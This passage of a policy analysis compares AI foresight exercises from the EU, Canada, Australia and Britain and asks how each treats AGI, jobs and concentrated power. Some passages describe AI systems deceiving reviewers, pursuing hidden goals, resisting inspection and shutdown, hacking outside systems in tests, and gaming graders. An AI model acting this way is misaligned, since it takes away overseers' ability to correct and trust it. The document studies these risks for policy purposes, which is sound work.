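ICFG criticised other parts of the report less convincingly. It said that ESPAS had overlooked pandemics from engineered pathogens, although earlier in the same commentary it had credited the report with stressing that risk. It also objected to the idea that the EU must balance innovation against protection from harm, arguing that clear rules can help innovation. Its example was Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, which created the early demand that made solar panels cheaper. But that law guaranteed producers a price for their electricity, so it is good evidence for subsidies but little evidence about whether safety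 requirements would help or hinder an AI company.

### The Commission names superintelligence

The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025) is, by contrast, a formal communication to the Parliament and the Council, so it states the Commission's own position. But it mostly sets out what the EU "should" do, with few deadlines or sums of money, which commits the Commission to much less than an official strategy would. The Commission began the series in 2020 and called this edition, the first of its new term, "transitional".

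The theme of the Commission's Strategic Foresight Report is "resilience 2.0", which means preparing for several possible futures before a crisis instead of reacting after one. The Commission drew on its own recent strategies, a public call for evidence, ESPAS, think tanks and the member states. A footnote on how AI may disrupt the labour market cites the Centre for Future Generations.

The main paragraph on AI calls it "a general-purpose technology with far-reaching implications for every domain of human activity". This is not the same as general-purpose AI. Economists use the phrase for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy, and a technology can do that without any single system being able to perform many different tasks. The paragraph then makes three points:

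- **Speed.** Few technologies have ever become popular so quickly.
- **Power.** AI gives people abilities that only governments or experts used to have, and the Commission's examples include advanced bioweapons and cyberattacks.
- **Concentration.** A few global companies influence research agendas and even the direction of policy, which blurs the line between public and commercial activity. In a separate passage on digital services, the Commission notes that three American companies control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure.

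The European Commission concludes from this that there is an urgent need to reflect on various scenarios, "including the extremes", but its report contains no scenarios. For the point about power, the Commission cites in a footnote *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The essay is mainly about what the world could gain from AI that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most fields, an extreme scenario that the Commission could have used as a starting point.

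The recommendations are more specific than anything in *Global Trends to 2040*. The Commission says the EU and its member states must ensure that companies can safely develop frontier AI (the most capable models) in Europe, and must prepare for "profound shifts" in work and security. It also says the EU should assess and reduce the risks of "misuse, malfunction or misalignment" in the most advanced models. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend, so the Commission treats keeping AI under control as a job for public policy. It presents two existing projects as promising: AI Gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it describes as a de facto standard for the safety of advanced AI.

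The European Commission wants the EU to show "ethical and science-based leadership" on controversial new technologies and to promote international governance of them. Its examples are superintelligence, human augmentation, advanced ocean exploration and solar radiation modification (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). The report does not define superintelligence or suggest when it might arrive. It also does not use the term AGI, although the Commission's research department had commissioned a paper on AGI two years earlier.

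Solar radiation modification gets its own short box, which explains what the technology is meant to do, calls the potential benefits highly uncertain, and warns that several countries could test it although no international framework governs research or use. A box of the same length on superintelligence could have shown readers what precaution was supposed to mean in this case by covering who is trying to build it, why experts disagree about whether people could control it, and which international rules are missing.

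The report recommends both building frontier AI in Europe and taking a precautionary approach to superintelligence, and those aims may conflict. Frontier companies are the most likely to build superintelligence, and the Commission does not say at what point a European developer should stop. A European developer would give the EU more influence over how these systems are built and, in the Commission's words, "what goals they optimise for". But it would also add a competitor to the race, with the danger described in the Ottawa paper's Rogue ASI scenario. Either view is defensible, and a foresight report would have been a good place to compare them.

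### Policies that depend on how capable AI becomes

The European Commission expects the EU to have 17 million fewer people of working age in 2040 than in 2023. A smaller workforce would pay less tax on wages while pensions and healthcare became more expensive. The Commission therefore wants to shift taxes from labour to activities that harm others, such as pollution. It also sees regular migration as one way to fill jobs.

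The tax proposal could make sense with or without very capable AI. If machines replaced many workers, revenue from wage taxes would fall even faster, and a government that relied less on it would be better protected. But pollution taxes alone would not be enough, because they bring in less as pollution falls. A government that expected large-scale automation might also need to tax company profits or the AI systems themselves, options the Commission does not discuss.

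The case for migration depends more on AI. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups, gave its opinion on the Commission's report in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*. The committee asks for stress-tested analysis of labour migration as "a fundamental economic necessity", given the shrinking workforce. Migration would be less necessary if AI could do most office work, though Europe might still need nurses and builders from abroad. A stress test that varied only birth rates and economic growth would miss this effect. The committee also asks for a joint foresight exercise to produce visions shared by all EU institutions, which would go further than ESPAS's descriptive reports.

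### From the 2025 report to rogue agents

The European Commission promised that from 2026 its foresight reports would explore alternative scenarios, and that the next one would cover the EU's future in a changing world. Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling*, a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, listed that report as in preparation in early 2026. The Commission collected evidence for it from 11 December 2025 to 22 January 2026. In its short description of the project, the Commission promises a "fresh and comprehensive" analysis of the EU's long-term role and the geopolitics around it, and does not mention AI.

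AI would be hard to leave out of such an analysis. In the Ottawa paper's Hypercompetition scenario, only one of the five companies that own a superintelligence is outside the United States and China. Europe's place in the world would depend partly on whether that company was European and, if it was not, on what the EU could offer or refuse the others.

Meanwhile, the Commission had begun to mention AI incidents in its routine work. Its *Commission work programme 2027*, dated 4 November 2026, opens with a list of recent shocks that includes "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks, energy prices, drought and wildfires. It was probably referring to incidents like those Anthropic described that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real outside systems during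 security tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet.

These incidents were far from an AI takeover. The models had been given hacking tasks and told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. But the systems were acting on real computers rather than producing text for a colleague to read, so they fit ICFG's description of AI that plans and decides for itself much better than the digital co-worker of 2024.

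### AI in the horizon scans

Horizon scanning is meant to find such developments early. *Global Trends to 2040* includes two items about AI from the ESPAS scans. One is the box on digital co-workers, and the other describes "AI generated worlds", software that could create virtual worlds in real time for training, education or healthcare. Noonan and colleagues see a social risk in this, because people who each live in a world tailored to them may have weaker ties to one another.

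The European Commission used four more items from the scans in its 2025 report, and one of them is partly about AI. Wearable devices may soon collect data from the nervous system, and language models could use it to respond to people's emotions. Together with algorithms that predict which posts will spread, this might let somebody steer the political behaviour of whole societies. The Commission suggests privacy rights may have to cover such data.

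All three items are imaginative, and the last is alarming. Each describes a new use for something AI could already do. None describes AI becoming much more capable, for example by working for days without supervision or speeding up AI research. A scan for new applications can easily miss this kind of change, because a more capable model may at first look like a better version of an existing product.

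### The 2040 reference scenarios

The Joint Research Centre's four scenarios, published in 2023, are the EU's nearest equivalent to the Canadian and Australian sets. They explore the EU's standing in the world in 2040, and the Commission intended them for general use in debates and stress tests. The scenarios differ on seven questions: social values, geopolitical power, the response to environmental damage, the supply of food, water, energy and health, the leading technologies, how Europe works, and which institutions it belongs to.

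| Scenario | The world in 2040 | Prominent technologies |
|---|---|---|
| *Storms* | Regional blocs turn inwards and cooperation on climate collapses | Recycling, defence, adaptation to climate change |
| *Endgame* | Growth and competitiveness come before well-being and equality | Biomedicine, human enhancement, space, virtualised industry |
| *Struggling synergies* | Countries fight climate change together but neglect other environmental problems | Climate technology, environmental monitoring, low-cost care for the elderly |
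| *Opposing views* | A "regenerative" and an "exploitative" alliance compete | Climate and circular technology on one side, genetic modification and biomedicine on the other |

AI drives none of these four futures. It is absent from the overview of their main features, though some of these, such as virtualised industry, would presumably use it. In the background research, the Joint Research Centre states that automation and AI will increasingly complement, enhance and even replace human work. The Centre lists automation's effect on society among the major unknowns, but did not make it one of the seven questions.

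In *Storms*, the internet has split into rival networks by 2040, scientists rarely work with colleagues in other blocs, and innovation has slowed. The EU has an ageing electorate, turns refugees away, and spends heavily on pensions, healthcare and defence. Such a society would have strong reasons to automate, both to replace missing workers and to keep up with hostile neighbours. Yet its research priorities are medicine, materials, climate adaptation and weapons, and the story does not mention AI. Isolated laboratories and disrupted supplies of raw materials might well hold AI back, but the Joint Research Centre does not offer this explanation, so a reader cannot tell whether AI has stalled or the Centre did not consider it.

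This is partly excusable because the work began in 2020, and most of it took place before ChatGPT made AI a common topic among officials. The scenarios are also deliberately broad so that departments can add their own subjects. However, leading AI companies were already aiming for AGI. The Joint Research Centre had also chosen its research topics for "general ignorance, unfamiliarity, discomfort, and curiosity", and AGI would have met all four criteria.

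Gaps in a reference set of scenarios matter more than gaps in an ordinary set because other bodies build on it. According to *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) developed its own five futures, which also extend to 2040, by identifying emerging issues and exploring them within the Joint Research Centre's scenarios and a second set from the Commission's research department. FRA arranged its futures along two axes, from a strong to a weak EU and from collaborative to hostile global relations. AI could still enter the futures through the emerging issues, but neither axis measures how capable it has become. This omission matters for rights such as human review of automated decisions, which depend on the reviewer being able to judge what the AI has done.

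## Foresight commissioned for EU research policy: the 2023 AGI paper and the 2040 AI scenarios

The European Commission's research department has commissioned outsiders to write about AGI far more openly than the EU institutions do in their joint reports. It received a paper on AGI in 2023, and in 2025 its contractors wrote five scenarios for 2040, one of them about AGI and superintelligence. The department obtained both through Foresight on Demand, which FRA describes as an expert service under a framework contract with the department. Such a contract sets the general terms in advance, so officials can order a study without negotiating everything from scratch.

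### A paper on AGI for Horizon Europe

*Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023) is a 15-page paper labelled a "rapid exploration". Jerome Glenn wrote it on request for the 2025 to 2027 strategic plan of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme. He runs the Millennium Project, an international futures organisation, which announced the paper in *Artificial General Intelligence. Issues and Opportunities* (2023).

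Glenn sorts AI into three kinds. Artificial narrow intelligence does one job, such as playing chess or translating speech. AGI can reason and solve unfamiliar problems much as humans can, but people set its goals. It can look for information, phone people and interview them, and rewrite its own code to keep getting smarter. ASI is AGI so advanced that it sets its own goals "independent of human awareness or understanding".

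Glenn therefore separates AGI from ASI by who sets the goals, whereas the usual definitions separate them by ability. An obedient system that outdid every scientist in the world would usually count as ASI, but Glenn would call it AGI. In his terms, the Ottawa paper's two futures with a controllable superintelligence are futures with AGI. Readers who miss this difference may think he is worried about much weaker systems than the ones he has in mind.

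He also warns against confusing AGI with general-purpose AI, which he places in a "gray area" between narrow and general AI. His examples include ChatGPT, then about three months old, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. European debate then covered general-purpose AI but not AGI. A December 2022 conference at the European Parliament, for instance, dealt only with general-purpose AI.

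Glenn is less careful about who is trying to build AGI. He cites useful evidence from a 2020 survey, which found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. But he also argues that President Putin and the Chinese government, in its 2017 AI plan, must have meant AGI when they spoke of leading the world in AI, because narrow AI already existed. A country can want to lead in a technology that already exists, and Glenn himself notes that the term "AGI" does not appear in the Chinese plan.

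### Values and safeguards from the start

Most of the paper is about what Glenn calls initial conditions, the values and safeguards that an AGI has from the start. His suggestions include continuous audits, a record of decisions like an aircraft's flight recorder, human supervision whenever the system copies itself, and an off-switch that it cannot disable. He thinks these conditions will determine, or at least influence, whether a later ASI benefits humanity.

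If an ASI sets its own goals and nobody understands how, it might discard whatever its makers gave it. Glenn argues that governing the initial conditions nevertheless seems to be the only way to influence an ASI at all. Parents similarly cannot choose an adult child's goals but can affect them through upbringing. The comparison gives some hope but no guarantee, and children, unlike an ASI, share their parents' biology.

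Glenn recognises several of the difficulties. He asks whether anyone could inspect an AGI that resisted inspection and kept rewriting its code, and whether developers could stop a system from learning how they evaluate it. One item on the list of conditions, how to build an AGI that is more intelligent than people but not more powerful, is an unsolved problem.

He sketches three ways in which AGI might develop:

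- **In parallel with humanity.** Countries agree on a treaty, auditors check every AGI continuously, and Interpol can freeze one that fails an audit or has no licence. A UN agency uses its own AGI to help supervise the others, because nothing else can keep up with them.
- **By merging with people.** Brain implants connect enough people to AI for humans and machines to evolve together. Glenn points to early work by the companies Neuralink and Synchron.
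- **Through an uncontrolled race.** Countries, companies and criminals build different AGIs under a weak treaty. The systems interact, and an ASI emerges without anybody noticing.

All three assume that AGI arrives, so they cover how to prepare for it rather than whether it will happen. The treaty version is also circular, because if people need a trustworthy AGI to check the other AGIs, they first have to establish by some other means that it is trustworthy.

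The paper covers several dangers besides loss of control. One country or company might use AGI to dominate the rest, and a race for the lead might end in war. Criminals might adapt AGI as easily as researchers repurposed a drug-discovery program, which listed 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. AGI might also make disinformation far worse, though Glenn adds that AGI could help counter it.

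He argues that AGI will differ from earlier technologies, which created more jobs than they destroyed. He gives seven reasons, including faster change and the internet's ability to spread inventions. The strongest is that a machine can learn how someone does a job and then do it better. The other six might only make the transition harder, but this one could also apply to the new jobs people would otherwise move into.

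### How to govern AGI, and how soon

Glenn believes a governance system must keep pace with AGI, apply worldwide and exist before the first AGI does. He admits that each requirement looks unfeasible and that all three together look impossible, but notes that people once thought the same of flying and landing on the moon. He lists seven possible models and finds fault with every one:

| Model | Glenn's assessment |
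|---|---|
| An agency with enforcement powers, like those for nuclear energy or world trade | Easiest to understand, but probably too static |
| An expert panel alongside treaties, as with climate change | Has not produced a governance system for the climate |
| An online system that pools knowledge and governs through information | Would help people choose an AGI, but may not be enough to govern one |
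| Committees that rely on national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Flexible, but developers could avoid the standards in too many ways |
| Audits and licences based on international technical standards | Would affect what people buy, but needs every country to ratify |
| Separate tasks for existing international bodies | Likely to happen in part, but would miss some AGI systems |
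| A decentralised, partly autonomous "TransInstitution" | Perhaps the most effective, but the hardest to set up |

He gives the least explanation of the option he rates as potentially the most effective. He says that both ideas behind it are new, but does not say who would belong to such an institution or how it would stop a developer who broke the rules. A government would find it easier to start from licences or a nuclear-style agency, whose weaknesses are already familiar.

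Glenn argues that work on governance is urgent because a treaty and a working governance system might take ten, twenty or more years, and some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. Counting from 2023, either could arrive as early as 2033. He also mentions experts who thought AGI could arrive before 2030. If it does, even the fastest treaty on his schedule would come at least three years too late.

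Glenn uses the same delay to reassure people who fear that regulation will stifle AGI research. He tells them that no enforceable rules could exist for ten years or more, so early work could continue. But if AGI arrives within those ten years, the rules will come too late to meet his requirement that they precede it. The paper should have included a plan for that case, such as temporary national licences or an agreement among the few leading developers.

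Glenn makes nine recommendations. He wants the EU to write its own draft of an AGI treaty, bring other governments and companies into talks, and discuss enforcement with Interpol. He also wants it to fund research into beneficial initial conditions for AGI, ways to enforce them and new auditing methods, and to train Commission staff to manage the transition. He raises the possibility of giving AI to poorer countries so that they do not depend on unregulated systems from elsewhere. The research proposals fit Horizon Europe best because it is a funding programme, much better suited to paying for work on audits than to negotiating a treaty.

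He leaves open whether the EU should fund an AGI project run by the Commission, decentralised development by many programmers, or both. Any of these options would bring the EU into the race he warns about, and he does not discuss whether it should stay out.

### AGI in the full study

The paper contributed to a larger European Commission study, *Foresight on demand* (2023), published that December to support the same strategic plan. The study also contains six scenarios about the wider context of research policy, ranging from genuine collaboration to open hostility, according to the Austrian notice *Commission publishes Foresight report for Horizon Europe's next Strategic Plan* (2023).

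Weber, Havas and Kastrinos treat AGI as one of eleven possible disruptions in *Conclusions*, the study's final chapter. The others include climate change, a hydrogen economy and organised crime. They ask whether society should slow AGI down and place it under strong control so that institutions can keep up. They also mention "existential threats from artificial general intelligence" in a passage on Europe's bargaining position. They think Europe is at a disadvantage when countries negotiate over rules because it is strong in science but weaker in technology.

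The 2023 AGI paper uses three questions to explain why AGI is a hard subject for research policy: how well people understand a problem, how much power Europe has over it, and how far people agree about what they want. An emergency programme directed from the top, which the paper calls the "war path", suits a problem that is well understood and has an agreed solution, but AGI meets neither condition. The paper describes a perceived need for a "crowd path", on which most of the world cooperates, but also a consensus that markets will mostly govern the technology.

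Weber and colleagues' advice is hard to reconcile with Glenn's. For AGI and other fast-moving fields, they recommend exploring many directions and scaling them up quickly, much as the European Innovation Council does with start-ups, whereas Glenn wants safeguards in place before AGI exists. Weber and colleagues also ask for early public debate and a balance between precaution and risk-taking. But if a funded company came close to AGI before that debate ended, officials would not know from this chapter whether to give it more money or tell it to wait.

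### Science in 2035

In July 2023 Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, asked for scientific advice on the use of AI in research. As part of its response, the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which gives the Commission independent advice, held a foresight workshop with the School of International Futures in Brussels on 26 and 27 October. Twenty-seven scientists, technologists and other experts took part. SAPEA, a consortium of European academies, published the report, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*, in 2024.

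The main question was what AI could do for scientific productivity and innovation, and what benefits, incentives and challenges it would bring to European research and society. Participants had to imagine 2035, and thought AI would probably not be creative by then, in the sense of producing genuinely new ideas such as mathematical theorems. AI was already proving new theorems by 2026. Participants also expected curiosity to remain a human trait, while AI would test hypotheses, analyse data, summarise the literature and perhaps help to supervise doctoral students.

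Some of the futures were more radical than this assumption suggests. Because AI often cannot explain its results, scientists might divide into those who look for explanations and those who only test whether an answer works. The second approach might cause a boom in discoveries, after which the scientific profession as we know it would disappear. In the most extreme version, only a small share of today's kind of scientists remain, and other people do science as a hobby with AI's help. Participants also imagined data sets replacing papers as the main product of research, and the humanities gaining prestige as AI took over data-heavy fields.

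It is hard to see how an uncreative AI could make most scientists unnecessary. One explanation is that most research is routine and only a few people supply the ideas. Another is that the participants disagreed, which would not be visible in the report because it does not attribute views to individuals. These explanations lead to different policies. If ideas remain scarce, the EU should train and attract more original researchers, but if AI also supplies the ideas, money for laboratories and computing might achieve more.

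The proposals mostly follow from the more modest picture. They include certification for training data, labels distinguishing human from synthetic data, longer grants, a budget for "crazy ideas" and a European AI institute. Participants also wanted models built for specific research tasks because they considered general-purpose models ineffective. That preference would have looked riskier beside a scenario in which a general model overtook the specialised ones. Glenn had described such systems for the Commission eight months earlier, but SAPEA says AI may never reach human-level curiosity.

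### The 2040 scenario sprint

The next project dealt more directly with AI's technical future. Fraunhofer ISI's *The Futures of AI* describes a study for the Commission by the German institute, Visionary Analytics, the Austrian Institute of Technology and two other partners. The partners examined trends in AI and its use across industries, wrote scenarios, and drew conclusions for research policy. Fraunhofer's main contribution was a "scenario sprint", in effect a shortened scenario process. The institute says the project ran from January to March 2025. The Joint Research Centre's reference scenarios took two and a half years. Speed is an advantage with AI, but it leaves less time to test whether the scenarios make sense.

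*What can Europe's AI-future look like?* (Beckert and Cuhls) describes five scenarios for 2040 that Commission officials and experts created together. Kerstin Cuhls organised the process, and her colleague Bernd Beckert interviewed her about it.

In the scenario *Europe Leads a unique AI Revolution*, the EU overtakes the United States and China. American technology companies have spent billions on large language models and cannot easily change course, while European researchers have used public money to find other methods. The experts did not specify these methods. The scenario is weak in assuming that the American companies could not easily adopt other methods. DeepMind, part of Google's parent company, had built a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, without human games to learn from, and a rich company can also buy a European start-up that finds a better method.

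*EU Safety First Payoff in the Long Run* begins with a serious AI accident, which the scenario deliberately leaves vague. The public demands safety from both developers and users, and large investments follow. Trustworthy AI first succeeds in specialised niches and then spreads. The scenario assumes that customers will pay for safety and that the accident leaves them time to do so. The kind of accident also matters, because a faulty medical system would require different rules from an AI agent that escaped its operators' control.

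In *A rearmed EU among the frontrunners in the global AI race*, Europe catches up through military spending and investment in infrastructure and training. Beckert and Cuhls say little about how such a Europe would use its military AI, or whether its rivals would respond by spending more.

*EU attached to Transnational Global AGI and ASI Networks* is the scenario that names AGI and superintelligence. The systems partly make their own decisions, but large companies own them and collect the profits. The EU uses them to build attractive services, especially in education. Nobody leads any more, and Cuhls says it ultimately doesn't matter where the AI comes from.

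That last claim is doubtful. If the companies still control the systems, they or their governments can raise prices or cut Europe off, so it matters a great deal where the AI comes from. If the companies have lost control, Europe has a more serious problem than who leads in AI. According to the Ottawa paper, the first case could lead to war and the second to human extinction. In the European scenario, an autonomous superintelligence continues to supply educational services, and nothing in the interview explains why it would.

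In *The Global AI Winter*, AI systems still generate false answers, and companies cannot rely on them for important processes. The investment bubble bursts, stock markets crash worldwide, and researchers have to start again with less money. These events need not happen together. Investors could lose large sums while the technology kept improving, as happened with the internet after 2000, and companies could keep using imperfect AI wherever its output was easy to check.

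### What separates the five scenarios

The scenarios differ in how far AI advances and in Europe's position, though Beckert and Cuhls do not list the uncertainties behind them. One scenario centres on AGI and another on a dead end for current methods. Generative AI also reaches its limits in the scenario of European leadership, but someone has found an alternative. The safety and rearmament scenarios depend instead on European decisions and could happen at several levels of AI ability.

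This makes the set more useful for thinking about advanced AI than the Canadian scenarios of 2026 or the Australian briefing, in which AI's abilities hardly vary. The AI winter and the European revolution are especially useful to compare. Both start from the weaknesses of today's generative AI, and much of the difference between them depends on whether anyone funded other methods before those weaknesses became obvious, which a research department can do. If language models lead to AGI instead, funding other methods may achieve much less, so officials would want to know how likely current methods are to lead to AGI.

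The drawback is that AI's progress and Europe's position change together from one scenario to the next. AGI appears only in the scenario in which Europe has given up trying to lead, so the set does not cover what a rearmed Europe would do if another country reached AGI first, or how a Europe that put safety first would treat an AGI built elsewhere.

Cuhls also says that all the discussions about AI and innovation made it clear that people must decide at the crucial points. This is hard to reconcile with the AGI scenario, in which AI makes some of its own decisions. She sees AI as a sparring partner that can suggest unusual combinations and speed up automated laboratories, particularly in chemistry and medicine. She rates AI's creative value more highly than participants in the 2023 workshop did.

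### Five scenarios, then three

The final report, *The futures of artificial intelligence* (Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 4 May 2026, more than a year after the sprint. Cuhls is one of its seven authors, but the abstract refers to three scenarios rather than five and does not name them.

The final report's scenarios are probably not the three futures in which Europe catches up. According to the abstract, they concern "deep uncertainties about the future pathways of AI development", and Europe's AI future will depend partly on technological breakthroughs. Three success stories would be a poor way to explore such uncertainties, especially if they left out both AGI and the AI winter. More likely, the team merged the five scenarios from the sprint or wrote a new set around different technical paths. Neither the interview nor the abstract settles this, so the five are best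 read as the sprint's results and not as the final report's scenarios.

Mehnert and colleagues start from the practical problems European companies and organisations face with AI. Adoption is uneven, and fragmented markets, limited access to data, skills shortages and a lack of investment hold them back. The report's three strategic priorities are acting under uncertainty, strengthening competitiveness through adoption, and shaping a distinct European path for AI.

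The value of these priorities varies across the five scenarios. Adoption would help if AI kept improving and remained reliable. In an AI winter, companies would have reorganised around tools that did not work well enough, and in the AGI scenario wider adoption could deepen dependence on foreign owners. A distinct European path would help in the scenarios about new methods and safety, but would bring little advantage if AGI made leadership irrelevant. Better skills and access to data are safer priorities because they would be useful in most of these futures. The advice to act under uncertainty is sound, but a policy also needs to specify which signs would justify a change of course.

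### Outside authors and official ownership

Commissioned work made it easier to discuss AGI. Glenn could propose an AGI treaty and talks with Interpol about illegal AGI without committing any commissioner to either. The scenario team could devote a whole scenario to superintelligence, whereas the Commission's 2025 foresight report gave it one sentence. Some Commission staff were willing to discuss the subject, however. Officials helped create the 2040 scenarios, and Nikos Kastrinos, who co-wrote the chapter that mentions existential threats, worked for the Commission. They seem to have been freer to discuss AGI in a study with named authors than in a text that represented the Commission's position.

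This freedom also means that nobody has to respond. The workshop report from SAPEA carries the usual disclaimer and adds that the Commission is not responsible for how anyone uses it. It was clearer who stood behind the wider advice on AI in science, because all seven members of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors endorsed it in *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). Glenn was the sole author of his recommendations and worked outside government. He could take them elsewhere, and the Millennium Project submitted a paper by him with the same title to the United Nations for its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. That may have brought the ideas a larger audience, but it did not oblige the Commission to accept or reject them.

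A paper that no institution owns or has to defend may also get less checking. Glenn writes that forecasts put the damage from cybercrime at $25 trillion by 2025, but the title of the article he cites gives the figure as $10.5 trillion a year. The mistake does not affect his argument about AGI, but it makes the paper easier to dismiss.

The Commission could keep the advantage and reduce the drawback by publishing a short reply to each study it commissions. The Australian government already replies to parliamentary inquiries this way. In a reply to Glenn, the Commission could have said whether its research department would fund work on AGI audits, which part of the Commission should consider a treaty, and what developments in AI would make officials revisit the question.

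## How the scenarios compare with one another, with outside sets and with AI in late 2026

Only four of the main exercises from Canada, Australia and the EU describe a world with AGI or something close to it, and government foresight units wrote none of them. The comparison below ranks the exercises roughly by the most capable AI each one covers. A dash means the subject plays little or no part in the exercise's treatment of AI.

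| Exercise | End date | Highest capability | Loss of control | Effect on jobs | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa workshop paper by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026 | 2030 | ASI | Central to one of five scenarios | From retraining to the replacement of all human work | One or a few owners of ASI dominate the world |
| Glenn's paper for the European Commission, 2023 | None; AGI possible before 2030 | AGI, then ASI | Central | AI may also take the new jobs | One country or company might dominate |
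| EU scenario sprint, 2025 | 2040 | AGI and ASI in one of five scenarios | AI makes some of its own decisions | – | Large companies own the AGI |
| CSIRO's futures for work, 2016 | 2035 | Machines do the vast majority of human tasks better than people | – | From a net gain in jobs to many stranded workers | – |
| European Commission's foresight report, 2025 | None for AI | Superintelligence, in one sentence | Misalignment, in one recommendation | "Profound shifts" | A few companies influence research and policy |
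| ESPAS trend report, 2024 | 2040 | A "peer in human collaboration" | AI "taking over", in one sentence | Possible disruption of the economy and welfare state | Companies own technologies that society depends on |
| Ten insights from Policy Horizons Canada, 2025 | None | General-purpose AI; a later insight adds agents that run a business | Only over models in other people's hands | – | Private companies lead in cybersecurity and intelligence |
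| Four scenarios from Policy Horizons Canada, 2026 | 2035 | General-purpose AI | Small mishaps | Most jobs change but are not fully automated | Whole sectors depend on a few AI companies |
| Australia's briefing on AI and trust, 2023 | 2028 to 2033 | A digital twin that deals with government | One phrase in a list of risks | Automation makes up for a shortage of workers | Companies hold citizens' data |
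| EU workshop on AI in science, 2023 | 2035 | Strong research tools that lack creativity | – | Few of today's kind of scientist remain, at the extreme | – |
| CSIRO's outlook, 2022 | 2042 | AI that assists scientists | – | AI does not replace scientists | – |
| Joint Research Centre's reference scenarios, 2023 | 2040 | Not specified | – | Automation replaces some work | – |
| Canadian disruptions survey, 2024 | About 2030 for AI | Not specified | – | – | Billionaires run the world, in a separate entry |

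### Who reached AGI

People outside government wrote most of the boldest work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote for a think tank, and the Commission paid outside experts for Glenn's paper and the 2040 sprint. CSIRO is a public agency, but a bank and a professional association helped pay for its 2016 study.

A British government office has published such futures under much the same disclaimer that Canadian and EU bodies use, so official status is at most part of the explanation. The question each team wanted to answer probably mattered more. Australian officials asked how AI would affect trust in public services, and Policy Horizons Canada wanted to help departments that were adopting or regulating AI. A team can do either without mentioning AGI, whereas people who work on national security are used to asking about the worst case.

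Method also affected whether the scenarios included AGI. The three sets that include AGI or something close to it (the Ottawa paper, the 2040 sprint and CSIRO's 2016 study) are also the three that vary how capable AI becomes. This is partly because a team that treats capability as an uncertainty has to decide what the most capable AI would look like, while a team that simply describes AI as "everywhere" does not.

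The scenarios' end dates explain surprisingly little of the difference in how they treat AI. The Ottawa scenarios stop in 2030 and include superintelligence, while the Joint Research Centre looked ahead to 2040 and gave AI no leading role. Teams also did not become bolder as the technology improved, since CSIRO went further in 2016 than Policy Horizons Canada did ten years later.

Most of the exercises consider concentrated power in some form, but only Glenn and the Ottawa paper discuss loss of control at length. Concentration is already visible, since a few companies supply most advanced AI. Large-scale loss of control requires systems that act on their own, so teams that thought of AI as a tool had little reason to raise it.

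### Five British scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an example of an official set with capability as one of its main variables. The office rewrote all the scenarios from its 2023 set because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. The technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, worked on the new set.

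The method started in 2023 with five critical uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. For 2026 the office separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The six uncertainties are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, and each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each.

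Capability has three levels, which the office defines by comparing AI with people:

| AI in 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | *Slow Burn* | Organisations limit what AI may do, few people lose their jobs, and defences contain most harm |
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | *Open Frontier* | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and attackers outpace defenders |
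| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | *Augmented Growth* | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | *Transformation Economy* | AI displaces a large share of office workers, and most profits go abroad |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | *Take-Off* | AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control over critical systems |

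The middle level would meet a loose definition of AGI, and the highest would meet the usual one. Even the lowest, a capability score of 1, means AI substantially more capable than the systems of June 2026. In *Slow Burn*, for example, AI writes nearly all code and many office workers manage several agents a day.

The set's main strength is that it holds capability constant while other things change. *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* both score 1 for capability, but the first scores 4 for security and the second scores 2. A department can therefore see how much of a problem comes from what AI can do and how much from who has it.

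The effect of a rule requiring a human to review every automated decision depends on the scenario. In *Slow Burn*, the reviewer still has better judgement than the AI on sensitive cases. In *Augmented Growth*, the AI may be just as good, and the reviewer remains partly for legal and social reasons. In *Transformation Economy*, companies have strong incentives to remove the reviewer, and in *Take-Off*, the AI may deceive any reviewer who remains. The four Canadian scenarios allow the rule to be tested only where the reviewer has better judgement on sensitive cases, as in *Slow Burn*.

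Only one scenario in the British set reaches the highest capability. In it, control of the systems fails, safety comes second to an arms race, and the United States decides who gets access, so a reader cannot tell which of the dangers would remain if the systems were controllable. The sets are more useful together because the Ottawa paper includes two scenarios about controllable superintelligence.

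The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but acknowledges that laws, culture or limited access could prevent this. A sixth scenario, in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it, would have been a good test for a government that expects AI to raise productivity.

### The Brussels scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that had criticised ESPAS's timing, published *The future of AI* in July 2025. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, range from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. They depend mainly on whether AI speeds up AI research enough to produce fully autonomous, general-purpose agents or progress levels off, and on whether one developer dominates or several compete.

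In *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data. They train agents by having software grade their attempts at tasks, but the agents learn to fool the grader instead of mastering the tasks. Investment dries up, and a leading company stakes its future on one last training run, five times larger than any publicly known.

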